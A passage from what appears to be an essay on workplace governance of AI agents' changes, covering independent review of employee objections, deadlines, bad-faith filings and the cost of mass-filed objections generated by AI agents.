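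The commentary does not give the department any power to suspend or reverse a change. Without that power, or a reviewer who has it, the department could sympathize with the engineer but not change her rota. The best arrangement is for the department to receive and screen objections and support the people who file them, while an independent reviewer decides the disputes. If the department helped one side prepare its case and then judged it, the manager could reasonably complain of bias.

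### Delay, bad faith and mass filing

Managers may worry that reviews will slow the company down, and objectors have as much reason to dislike delay. Lyons and colleagues note that people tend to see slow and costly procedures as less fair. In the loan study, 47 of the 267 participants mentioned speed as an advantage of having no human involved. Screening and short reviews keep most disputes brief, and a published deadline limits how long the rest can take. Any suspension should continue if the company misses the deadline, but lapse if the objector fails to answer a reasonable question in time.

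Some objections will be dishonest or spiteful. A rival team might dispute a workflow change just to hold up a project. The reviewer should still look at the evidence, because someone with a bad motive can be right about the facts, but the company should limit what such a person can gain. An objection that does not trigger a suspension delays nothing, and the screener can refuse a repeat that adds no new evidence. The company should discipline only people who knowingly invent evidence. If it punished everyone whose objection failed, many honest objectors would stay silent because they cannot be sure of winning.

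Automated filing is a more serious problem because writing an objection now takes almost no effort, while reviewing one still takes time. Suppose an employee's AI agent files 400 objections in an afternoon. If they all concern the same ten changes, software can group them by change number, and they add only ten cases, or about seven hours of work at the invented company's rates. If they concern 400 different changes, they add more than 290 hours. Rejecting all of them at screening would still take 67 hours.

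Screening by stakes therefore can't cope with mass filing on its own. If a named employee had to adopt each objection, as with evidence from agents, and identify a specific fault, most mass-filed objections would never reach a screener. The company should not ban AI-written objections, because a returns clerk who writes poorly may need the help. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* recommends shared complaint templates for this reason. The company also should not reject objections because their wording matches, since ten engineers who submit the same text about the same rota may agree with one another.

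The number of objections also depends on the number of changes. If agents make 1,000 changes a week and the company can properly review only ten serious disputes in that time, it can hire more reviewers or let its agents make fewer changes. Limiting objections would shorten the queue without reducing the number of bad changes.
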